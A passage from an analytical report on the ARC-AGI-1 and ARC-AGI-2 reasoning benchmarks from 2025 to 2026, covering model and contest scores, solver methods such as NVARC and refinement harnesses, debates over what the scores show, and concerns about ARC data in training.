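Four of the five models produced fewer correct programs than correct grids, by 10 to 21 points. Over four-fifths of the failed programs ran without errors but applied the wrong rule. The gap that Beger and colleagues found in o3 therefore persists in newer models, at roughly the same size. The exception is Kimi, which produced slightly more correct programs than correct grids.

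The last column is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because anyone would pass all five tests less often than any single one. If GPT-5.4's results on the five tests had been independent, it would have passed them all on 34% of the puzzles, but it passed them all on 47%. The researchers also didn't give the five tests to people, who might also find inventing a puzzle harder than solving one. On the new P-ARC puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

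*PotARCin* also reports that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. It found that a model's correct program agreed with its wrong answer to another test only 21% of the time, but this figure means little because the two must disagree unless the program has a flaw that the check missed. The rate at which models with correct programs failed the other tests is more useful. By the paper's counts, GPT-5.4 misjudged only 3% of the pairs it had to classify after writing a correct program, but it failed to invent a valid pair 18% of the time and to work backwards 13% of the time. Some of these failures may come from the fresh sessions, in which the model had to find the rule again. In two identical runs, GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 and 188 puzzles, but only 146 of these puzzles were the same in both runs.

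In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 concepts, each with ten test inputs, and tested eight open-weight reasoning models on them. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten inputs on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%.

This suggests shallow rules, since a solver that knows the rule should be able to apply it ten times, but slips could also explain part of the shortfall. A model that knew every rule but got one grid in ten wrong would get all ten right only 35% of the time. The study can't separate failures caused by slips from those caused by rules that hold only for some inputs. The researchers also left out commercial models so that others could reproduce the results, and those models may do better.

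There is clearer evidence of partial rules for the small networks trained only on the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues trained Vision ARC on the three demonstration pairs of each puzzle, without its usual extra training at test time, and it solved all ten inputs on 2% of the puzzles. With 24 pairs per puzzle it solved 58%, more than any of the language models did with three. The network could evidently represent most of the rules but couldn't infer them from three pairs, and inferring rules from a few examples is what ARC-AGI-1 is supposed to test.

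They also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity after it had read the last demonstration pair, and tested whether the activity for a puzzle was closer to that for a puzzle with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving, than to that for a puzzle with a different one. At the best layer, it was closer 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and still 72% when the puzzles being compared looked alike. For shared concepts, such as containment, the figure was 65%. So the model represents something general across puzzles with different rules and layouts, though it reflects what happens to the objects more than the concepts ConceptARC is built on. It is unknown whether the model uses this to produce its answers.

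### Little experience and little effort?

Pfister and Jud challenged the last condition in January 2025, arguing that a solver can solve ARC-AGI-1 by trying known operations in large numbers. Their definition of intelligence is close to Chollet's. An agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it can reach diverse goals in diverse worlds, and the less knowledge it needs to do so. Skill and intelligence can substitute for each other when the conditions are known in advance, so a solver that has practised on similar puzzles may need very little intelligence.

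They also distinguish between exploring a problem and exploiting it. Exploration, usually the hard part, means working out what kind of problem it is. Someone planning a journey, for example, might decide that the problem is one of weighing money against time. Comparing the routes afterwards is exploitation. They think a solver can skip exploration on ARC-AGI-1, because every puzzle is the same kind of search for operations that fit the example pairs.

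The claim that o3-preview worked by trying vast numbers of possible rules is based on Chollet's statement that its search "has to explore an enormous number of paths through program space". But Chollet was speculating, and in the same ARC Prize article he denied that the result was just brute force. The scores are better evidence of how it worked. With only six samples per puzzle, o3-preview had already earned most of its final score, so it must have been good at selecting which rules to try.

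The ConceptARC study also counts against the claim that the puzzles come with their framing supplied. On the same puzzles, people's rules were far more likely to describe shapes and objects, while the models' rules were more likely to describe cells, rows and values. Much of what went wrong for the models came from choosing the less useful description, so finding a good way to look at the grid seems to be part of the task.

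Pfister and Jud's argument about experience is stronger. A language model is pretrained on more text than a person could ever read, and ARC-AGI-1 scores aren't adjusted for this. Mondorf's finding that a model groups puzzles by familiar operations is also consistent with a solver that has many tools to draw on. The two sides still disagree about whether putting known tools together in a new way counts as intelligence. Pfister and Jud say it mostly doesn't when the tools are few and every attempt can be checked. Chollet thinks it does, because recombining stored knowledge for an unfamiliar task is the ability he had found missing in earlier language models. The o3 result can't settle this, because both sides can accept the same account of what the model did.

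If "little effort" means no more than a person would spend, o3-preview clearly failed the condition, because it cost several times what ARC Prize paid people. Later models meet it, at least when effort is measured in money, but none of these models meets the condition on experience.

### Chollet's later position

Chollet has settled on a view between that of the sceptics and his own first reaction. In 2025 he called ARC-AGI-1 the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible (recorded in Willison, 2025). On this view, a system that fails it is almost entirely unable to cope with the unfamiliar, but passing shows only that a system's fluid intelligence is not zero. The benchmark is then a threshold, and a score of 87% doesn't measure how much fluid intelligence a system has.

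In their January 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning models can adapt to tasks "somewhat removed" from what they know only if their training covered the broader field. If it did, and a computer can check the answers, they expect that developers can automate the work without new science. They maintain that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way.

This explanation accounts for much of the evidence, including how a model can solve unpublished puzzles and still do worse when punctuation replaces the digits. But it is hard to refute. In March 2026 Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that models did badly at the unfamiliar video games of ARC-AGI-3 because they are "reliant on memorization and retrieval". *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on those games with a specially adapted test set-up. The models may have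 gained the relevant knowledge in the meantime, or they may have needed less of it than Chollet thought. Deciding between the two would require establishing what knowledge a model has before testing it, and outsiders can't do that for any of the commercial models.

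## ARC-AGI-2: from under 5% to over 90%, 2025–2026

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after o3-preview's high scores on ARC-AGI-1. The new benchmark kept the old format and scoring but used new evaluation puzzles. Systems that had scored between 50% and 76% on ARC-AGI-1 scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2. By December 2026, a commercial model had reached 95.8%, and four contest teams had passed 85% on the private set with programs that ran offline.

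### What the new benchmark changed

The designers wanted to fix two flaws in ARC-AGI-1. Brute-force search could solve about half of its private tasks, and its evaluation sets had not been matched for difficulty. For ARC-AGI-2 they removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and they built public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each with similar difficulty. A much higher score on the public set than on a hidden one is therefore more likely to reflect the solver than a difference in difficulty. Nguyen and Trinh count 767 of ARC-AGI-1's 800 public tasks among the new benchmark's 1,000 training tasks.

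ARC Prize tested the new puzzles on members of the public with no special training. Between two and ten people attempted each one, and the designers kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved, as Chollet and colleagues report. People therefore solved 100% of the set collectively, but ARC Prize put the average tester's score at about 60%. On ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, the average crowd worker had scored 64.2% with three attempts and 60.2% with two.

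Many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have a single rule that a solver can state in a sentence. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 wanted puzzles with at least some of the following features:

- several rules that apply at once and affect each other;
- several steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before;
- a rule that changes with some cue in the grid;
- symbols whose meaning the puzzle itself defines.

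The puzzle below is invented, and much smaller than a real one, but it shows the last two features using the parts of task 0ca9ddb6, in which red cells got yellow corners and blue cells got orange sides. These are its demonstration pairs:

```
Input 1     Output 1      Input 2     Output 2
24017005    24017005      23084006    23084006
00000000    00000000      00000000    00000400
00000000    04040000      00000800    00004840
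00200000    00200000      00000000    00000400
00000000    04047070      00000000    03000000
00000100    00000100      02000000    32300000
00000000    00007070      00000000    03000000
```

In the first pair, the red cell (2) gets yellow corners (4), just as in the old puzzle. But the blue cell (1) now gets orange corners (7) instead of sides, and in the second pair the red cell gets green sides (3). No fixed link between colours and positions fits both pairs. The top row explains the difference. It starts with two pairs of colours, and each pair matches a coloured cell with its paint: red with yellow and blue with orange in the first grid, red with green and light blue (8) with yellow in the second. The row ends in grey (5) where the paint goes on the corners and in magenta (6) where it goes on the sides. So the solver has to look up each cell's paint in the key, check the last cell of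 the row to see where the paint goes, and leave the row itself alone:

```
Test input   Answer
13028005     13028005
00000000     00000808
00000020     00000020
00000000     03030808
00100000     00100000
00000000     03030000
00000000     00000000
```

Nguyen and Trinh point out that a legend, or key, in ARC-AGI-2 takes a new form in every puzzle, so the solver first has to notice that it is a legend. If it were always in the top row, a model could learn once how to read it. The grids are also much larger in the public evaluation set, where the median input has 361 cells, than in the training set, where it has 100.

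### The first scores

ARC Prize lists the six-sample version of o3-preview at 4% and $200 per puzzle, based on the o1-pro price. It marks the score as an estimate because the testing was only partial. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that the released o3 scored 3% at medium effort. The ARChitects' solver, which had won the 2024 contest with 53.5%, scored about 3%, and Wind's hand-written solver from 2020 scored under 2%. On 120 puzzles, 3% is three or four puzzles, so the differences between these scores are too small to rank the systems.

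In ARC Prize's December 2024 article on o3-preview, Chollet wrote that the next benchmark might reduce o3-preview's score to under 30% even at high compute, while a smart person with no training could still get over 95%. The estimated 4% is far below his 30% figure. The two aren't strictly comparable, because his figure allowed for the high-compute version, which used 1,024 samples, but that version scored only 12 points higher than the low-compute version on ARC-AGI-1.

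### Why the scores fell so far

Sceptics could take o3-preview's 4% score as proof that it had passed ARC-AGI-1 without any general ability to abstract. Its defenders could answer that the new puzzles were harder, and that the designers had picked them because existing programs failed on them.

The designers' choice of puzzles can't explain most of the fall in o3-preview's score. For 49% of ARC-AGI-1's private tasks, at least one entry in the 2020 contest had found the solution. Suppose the designers removed only puzzles of that sort, the semi-private set contained the same share of them, and every puzzle o3-preview missed was among the other 51%. It would then have solved 26.7 of every 51 remaining puzzles, or 52%. Even in this worst case, its score would have been 13 times the actual one. The designers also can't have aimed their puzzles at o3-preview from the start, because ARC Prize was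 already working on the new benchmark in the summer of 2024, months before OpenAI announced the model.

The extra difficulty is a better explanation, though it affected machines much more than people. The machines' scores fell by at least nine-tenths, while the average person's score fell by about 4 points at most. The human drop could have been larger with comparable testers, because ARC Prize and the earlier researchers recruited theirs differently, and ARC Prize's group could have been more capable or better motivated.

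Part of this drop must come from puzzles that require several correct steps. If a model finds a single rule 75.7% of the time, and a puzzle combines three such rules that it finds independently, it will solve 43% of the puzzles. With five rules it will solve 25%. But lowering the score to 4% would take between eleven and twelve rules, far more than the puzzles have. Larger grids also lower the score, because a model that gets 99.9% of cells right will complete 90% of 100-cell grids but only 70% of 361-cell ones. Bober-Irizar had already found that large grids lower models' scores and barely affect people's.

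Even together, these effects seem too small. o3-preview also seems to have had trouble with rules that depend on each other or on something in the grid, beyond the difficulty of finding each rule separately. That supports a moderate version of the sceptics' view, that whatever o3-preview had learned to do on ARC-AGI-1 did not carry over to combinations that ordinary people handle about as well as the old puzzles. But failing at these combinations doesn't show that its ability on the old puzzles was fake.

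### The 2025 contest and how NVARC won it

The 2025 contest gave each entry four Nvidia L4 graphics processors for 12 hours, again without internet access, to solve 240 hidden puzzles from the semi-private and private sets combined. That allowed about 12 minutes on one processor for each puzzle. NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won with 24.03% on the private set, at 20 cents per puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%. Both had scored over 50% on ARC-AGI-1 the year before. Guillermo Barbadillo, who had scored 40% that year, came fifth with 6.53%.

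NVARC reused the ARChitects' 2024 method of test-time training, depth-first search and scoring across transformed puzzles, and put most of its new effort into training data. According to NVIDIA, its puzzle generator broke ideas down into concepts and built new puzzles from them in stages, using increasingly strong open-weight language models. The compute-heavy reasoning took place before the contest, and the small model NVARC submitted only had to recognise and adapt patterns. The main model has about 4 billion parameters and is based on Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. NVARC trained it on 3.26 million examples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic.

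Nguyen and Trinh reran the model that NVARC released and describe what happens to each puzzle:

1. The program makes 128 altered copies of the demonstrations, using 8 rotations and reflections with 16 colourings of each, and trains a fresh low-rank correction to the weights on them.
2. It presents each test input in 16 versions.
3. For each version, a depth-first search keeps every answer grid whose probability stays above 20%. There can be at most four of these.
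4. The model rates each candidate grid again in eight new versions of the puzzle.
5. The two candidates with the highest scores become the two guesses.

The score of a candidate s is

> score(s) = number of times the search found s − average of −log p(s) over the eight new versions

The last term is the ARChitects' product of probabilities in another form, since averaging the logarithms gives the logarithm of the geometric mean, but it matters less here. If the search finds one grid 12 times and the model gives it an average penalty of 0.5, and it finds another three times with a penalty of 0.1, the first scores 11.5 and the second 2.9. Agreement between versions decides most cases, and the probabilities mainly separate candidates that the search found about equally often.

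According to ARC Prize, the contest entry also included parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, the 7-million-parameter network that repeatedly revises its own answer. The released language model, which lacks these parts, still averaged 28.96% on the semi-private set in four runs by Nguyen and Trinh.

The ARChitects kept their 2024 design until August 2025, when a faster version with more scoring reached 16.94% on the contest's running leaderboard. They decided this approach would not be enough and switched to masked diffusion. A masked-diffusion model starts from a grid of hidden cells and fills them in over several rounds, so it can revise cells it has already written, unlike a model that writes from left to right. The team's final score of 16.53% was measured on the private set, unlike the earlier 16.94%, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the new design gained.

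Other entrants also relied on synthetic puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a contest system that used more than 2.3 million of them to train a LongT5 model of about 200 million parameters. MindsAI also uses a LongT5 model.

### Refinement harnesses and commercial models

Systems outside the contest could use the strongest commercial models, and in late 2025 the highest scores came from programs wrapped around these models, which ARC Prize calls refinement harnesses. They work much like Greenblatt's and Berman's 2024 solvers, with a model revising its solutions until one reproduces every demonstration pair. By 2025 Berman was evolving solutions written in plain English, while another developer, Eric Pang, kept using Python and had his program build up a library of useful functions.

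The start-up Poetiq produced the best-known harness. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself, at 81 cents per puzzle, and 54% in Poetiq's harness, at $30.57. That is a gain of 23 points for about 38 times the cost, or a little over 4 points per doubling. Poetiq reported a similar improvement with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle. Google's own long-reasoning mode, Gemini 3 Deep Think, was worse value at the time. It scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

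By early February 2026, Poetiq had lost its lead to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 54.2% without an outside harness at about half of Poetiq's price. ARC Prize had predicted in its review of 2025 that companies would build such refinement into the models they sell. But harnesses also improved. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reported a semi-private score of 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle.

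The table follows the climb. The contest entries are included for comparison, and a dash means there is no comparable cost.

| System | Date | Set | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples (estimate) | March 2025 | Semi-private | 4% | $200 |
| Released o3, medium effort | May 2025 | Semi-private | 3% | – |
| NVARC | November 2025 | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
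| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Late 2025 | Semi-private | 45% | $77.16 |
| Poetiq, with Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | Semi-private | 54% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | By February 2026 | Semi-private | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land's solver | February 2026 | Semi-private | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, later version | By mid-2026 | Semi-private | 84.6% | $13.62 |
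| Symbolica, with Claude Opus 4.6 | By mid-2026 | Public | 85.28% | $6.94 |
| Imbue, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | By mid-2026 | Public | 95.1% | $8.71 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Semi-private | 95.8% | – |
| Fields Model | December 2026 | Private | 91.25% | – |

The mid-2026 figures come from *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026), which describes another harness for Gemini 3.1 Pro that scored 87.8% on the public set at $3.98 per puzzle. The paper includes a warning that models may have seen the public puzzles in pretraining, so the scores may not hold on hidden ones. The warning is reasonable, since those puzzles had been online for over a year. As one check, Land's solver scored 76.11% on the public set, about 3 points more than on the semi-private set. He thinks that failures in OpenAI's service and a privacy mode that disabled tools hurt the semi-private run, and that some of the gap is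 a real loss on unseen puzzles. The gap may also be due to chance alone, because a score of 73% on 120 puzzles has a standard error of 4 points.

ARC Prize scored OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), which means the model missed about five of the 120 puzzles. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 had risen from 4% to 95.8% in 20 months. On ARC-AGI-1, the rise from GPT-4o's 5% to GPT-5.2 Pro's 90.5% had taken about as long, roughly 19 months, though it began with a model that didn't yet reason at length.

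### ARC data in the models

The organisers are cautious about these scores. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The prompt contained only lists of digits and did not mention ARC or say that the digits stood for colours, yet 3 is green and 6 is magenta in the standard display of the puzzles. ARC Prize concluded that the model must have learned so much ARC data that it could recognise a puzzle from the layout of its numbers.

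This is strong evidence of familiarity. The assignment of colours to digits is arbitrary, and someone who knew the ten colours but not their order would match two digits correctly only once in 90 tries. It is much weaker evidence that familiarity raised the score. The colour code appears in many papers, tutorials and programs, so a model could learn it without training on any puzzles, and knowing that 3 is green does not help find a puzzle's rule. The experiment by Beger and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2 lost 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 when other symbols replaced the digits, is better evidence of how much familiarity might help.

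ARC Prize describes the underlying problem as a new form of overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, so a hidden test set exposes the problem. ARC's hidden puzzles have new rules, but they come from the same designers as the public ones and draw on the same few ideas about objects, symmetry and counting. A model with enough practice on the public puzzles can therefore score highly on the hidden set too, and its score doesn't show how much it relied on that practice. The organisers believe this has happened with both benchmarks, but can't say how many points it added.

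An experiment by Nguyen and Trinh gives some evidence of the size of the effect, though only for a small model. They trained NVARC's model further on every public ARC puzzle they could label, 1,920 records from the two benchmarks, and its average semi-private score rose from 28.96% to 31.72%. They also built 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules, using a program to filter both. The program kept a rule only if the rule behaved differently from all the others on a fixed set of test grids, and kept a puzzle only if none of 12 simple shortcuts solved it. Adding these puzzles to the training did not improve the score.

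The synthetic puzzles had logical variety but did not look much like ARC. Each had the same kind of colour key along its border, and the typical output had a fifth as many cells as its input, while most ARC-AGI-2 outputs are the same size as their inputs. There were far fewer real puzzles, but they still helped. This fits the organisers' theory, since the benefit came from resemblance to the hidden set and not from general practice at finding rules. But the gain was under 3 points, and repeated runs of the same system vary by about 2. This model had also already trained on many real puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show how much the first exposure to them helped.

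"Overfitting" is arguably the wrong word, because in machine learning it means doing badly on unseen data, and these models do well on unseen puzzles, each with its own rule. Most people would call that learning. The organisers' real point is that the score shows only that a model can handle new puzzles of this type, not new problems in general. That seems correct, but it applied to ARC-AGI-1 from the beginning.

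In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on a different kind of task, small video games with no instructions. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored under 1% at first. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### The offline results of December 2026

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. Four teams scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private set, a threshold nobody had reached in the two previous contests, and shared a $150,000 bonus. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second, as Faisal reports. The winning score in 2025 was 24.03%. Chen also received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

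The winning score is unlikely to have passed the threshold by luck. Its standard error on 120 puzzles is 2.6 points, and it is more than two standard errors above the threshold. o3-preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 was less than one standard error above the threshold.

Nguyen and Trinh's work shows how much open models had improved under such limits. Their best system scored 56.67% on the semi-private set in November 2026, more than twice NVARC's winning score from 2025 on the same hardware. It used general reasoning models rather than a network built to predict grids. Its score was still far below the winners' scores, so it can't explain how they got past 85%.

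They started with Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning model with 27 billion parameters. ARC Prize had measured it at 42.4% with no time limit, at 45 cents per puzzle. On the contest machine it can write about 21 million tokens in 12 hours. The 240 hidden puzzles have around 340 test inputs, so each input gets about 62,000 tokens, enough for one long attempt but not two. Their first version scored 26.81%. They raised this to 44.03%, partly by training the model on 1,036 of its own successful chains of thought, but mostly by using the time better. Their program gives every input one long attempt before giving any input a second. It stops each attempt at a fixed length, since answers forced at that limit are rarely right. After each answer, the model also writes a short Python program for the rule, which is tested on the demonstration pairs. If the program passes, its output can serve as the other guess,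 and such guesses are usually correct.

Their best result came from a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains 512 small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. All the experts have to be in memory, even when they are not in use. That left little room on the four processors for the cache, which stores data about the text being processed, so the model could work on only a few puzzles at a time.

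Nguyen and Trinh therefore deleted experts. Their main guide was a measure of how much each one contributes:

> importance of an expert = average, over the tokens sent to it, of router weight × size of the expert's output

They also counted how often each expert was active on ARC training puzzles, and kept some experts that the model needs for writing programs. Cutting the experts per layer from 512 to 296 and using a more compact cache made room for 1.96 million tokens instead of 0.55 million. Choosing experts by the counts alone made the model less accurate, so how often the router picks an expert is evidently a poor guide to its importance. With this smaller model and a tool for checking its programs, they reached 56.67%. The contest's budget is $50 for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each. A year earlier, Poetiq spent $30.57 per puzzle to reach 54%.

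The private results rule out some doubts about the commercial scores. Contest programs run without an internet connection, so no company has ever received the private puzzles, whereas the semi-private ones have passed through the servers of every company whose models ARC Prize tested. Entrants also had little chance to tune their programs to the private set, because they saw only their semi-private scores during the contest, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. They used these scores heavily, and Nguyen and Trinh alone report 189 runs. In the contests up to 2024, by contrast, thousands of reported scores had leaked information about the same 100 private tasks that decided the prizes.

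In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that reaching 85% on these benchmarks was now mainly a matter of engineering, but that doing so efficiently still depended on "fundamental science and new ideas". Eleven months later four teams reached 85% within the contest's budget. If efficiency means low cost, either researchers found the new ideas quickly or engineering was enough. The prediction still stands if efficiency means learning from as little data as a person does, because entrants may train on as many puzzles as they like.

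For the same reason, an offline private test can't rule out the kind of overfitting that worries the organisers. A solver trained on a million similar puzzles still has what it learned from them when it runs offline. But the winners had to publish their work, so other researchers can now retrain a winning solver without its ARC-like puzzles and measure how far its score falls. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that with o3-preview. An open-weight language model's pretraining data may have included the puzzles, so the experiment would be cleanest with a network trained from scratch, such as the 76-million-parameter model that Faisal lists at 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.
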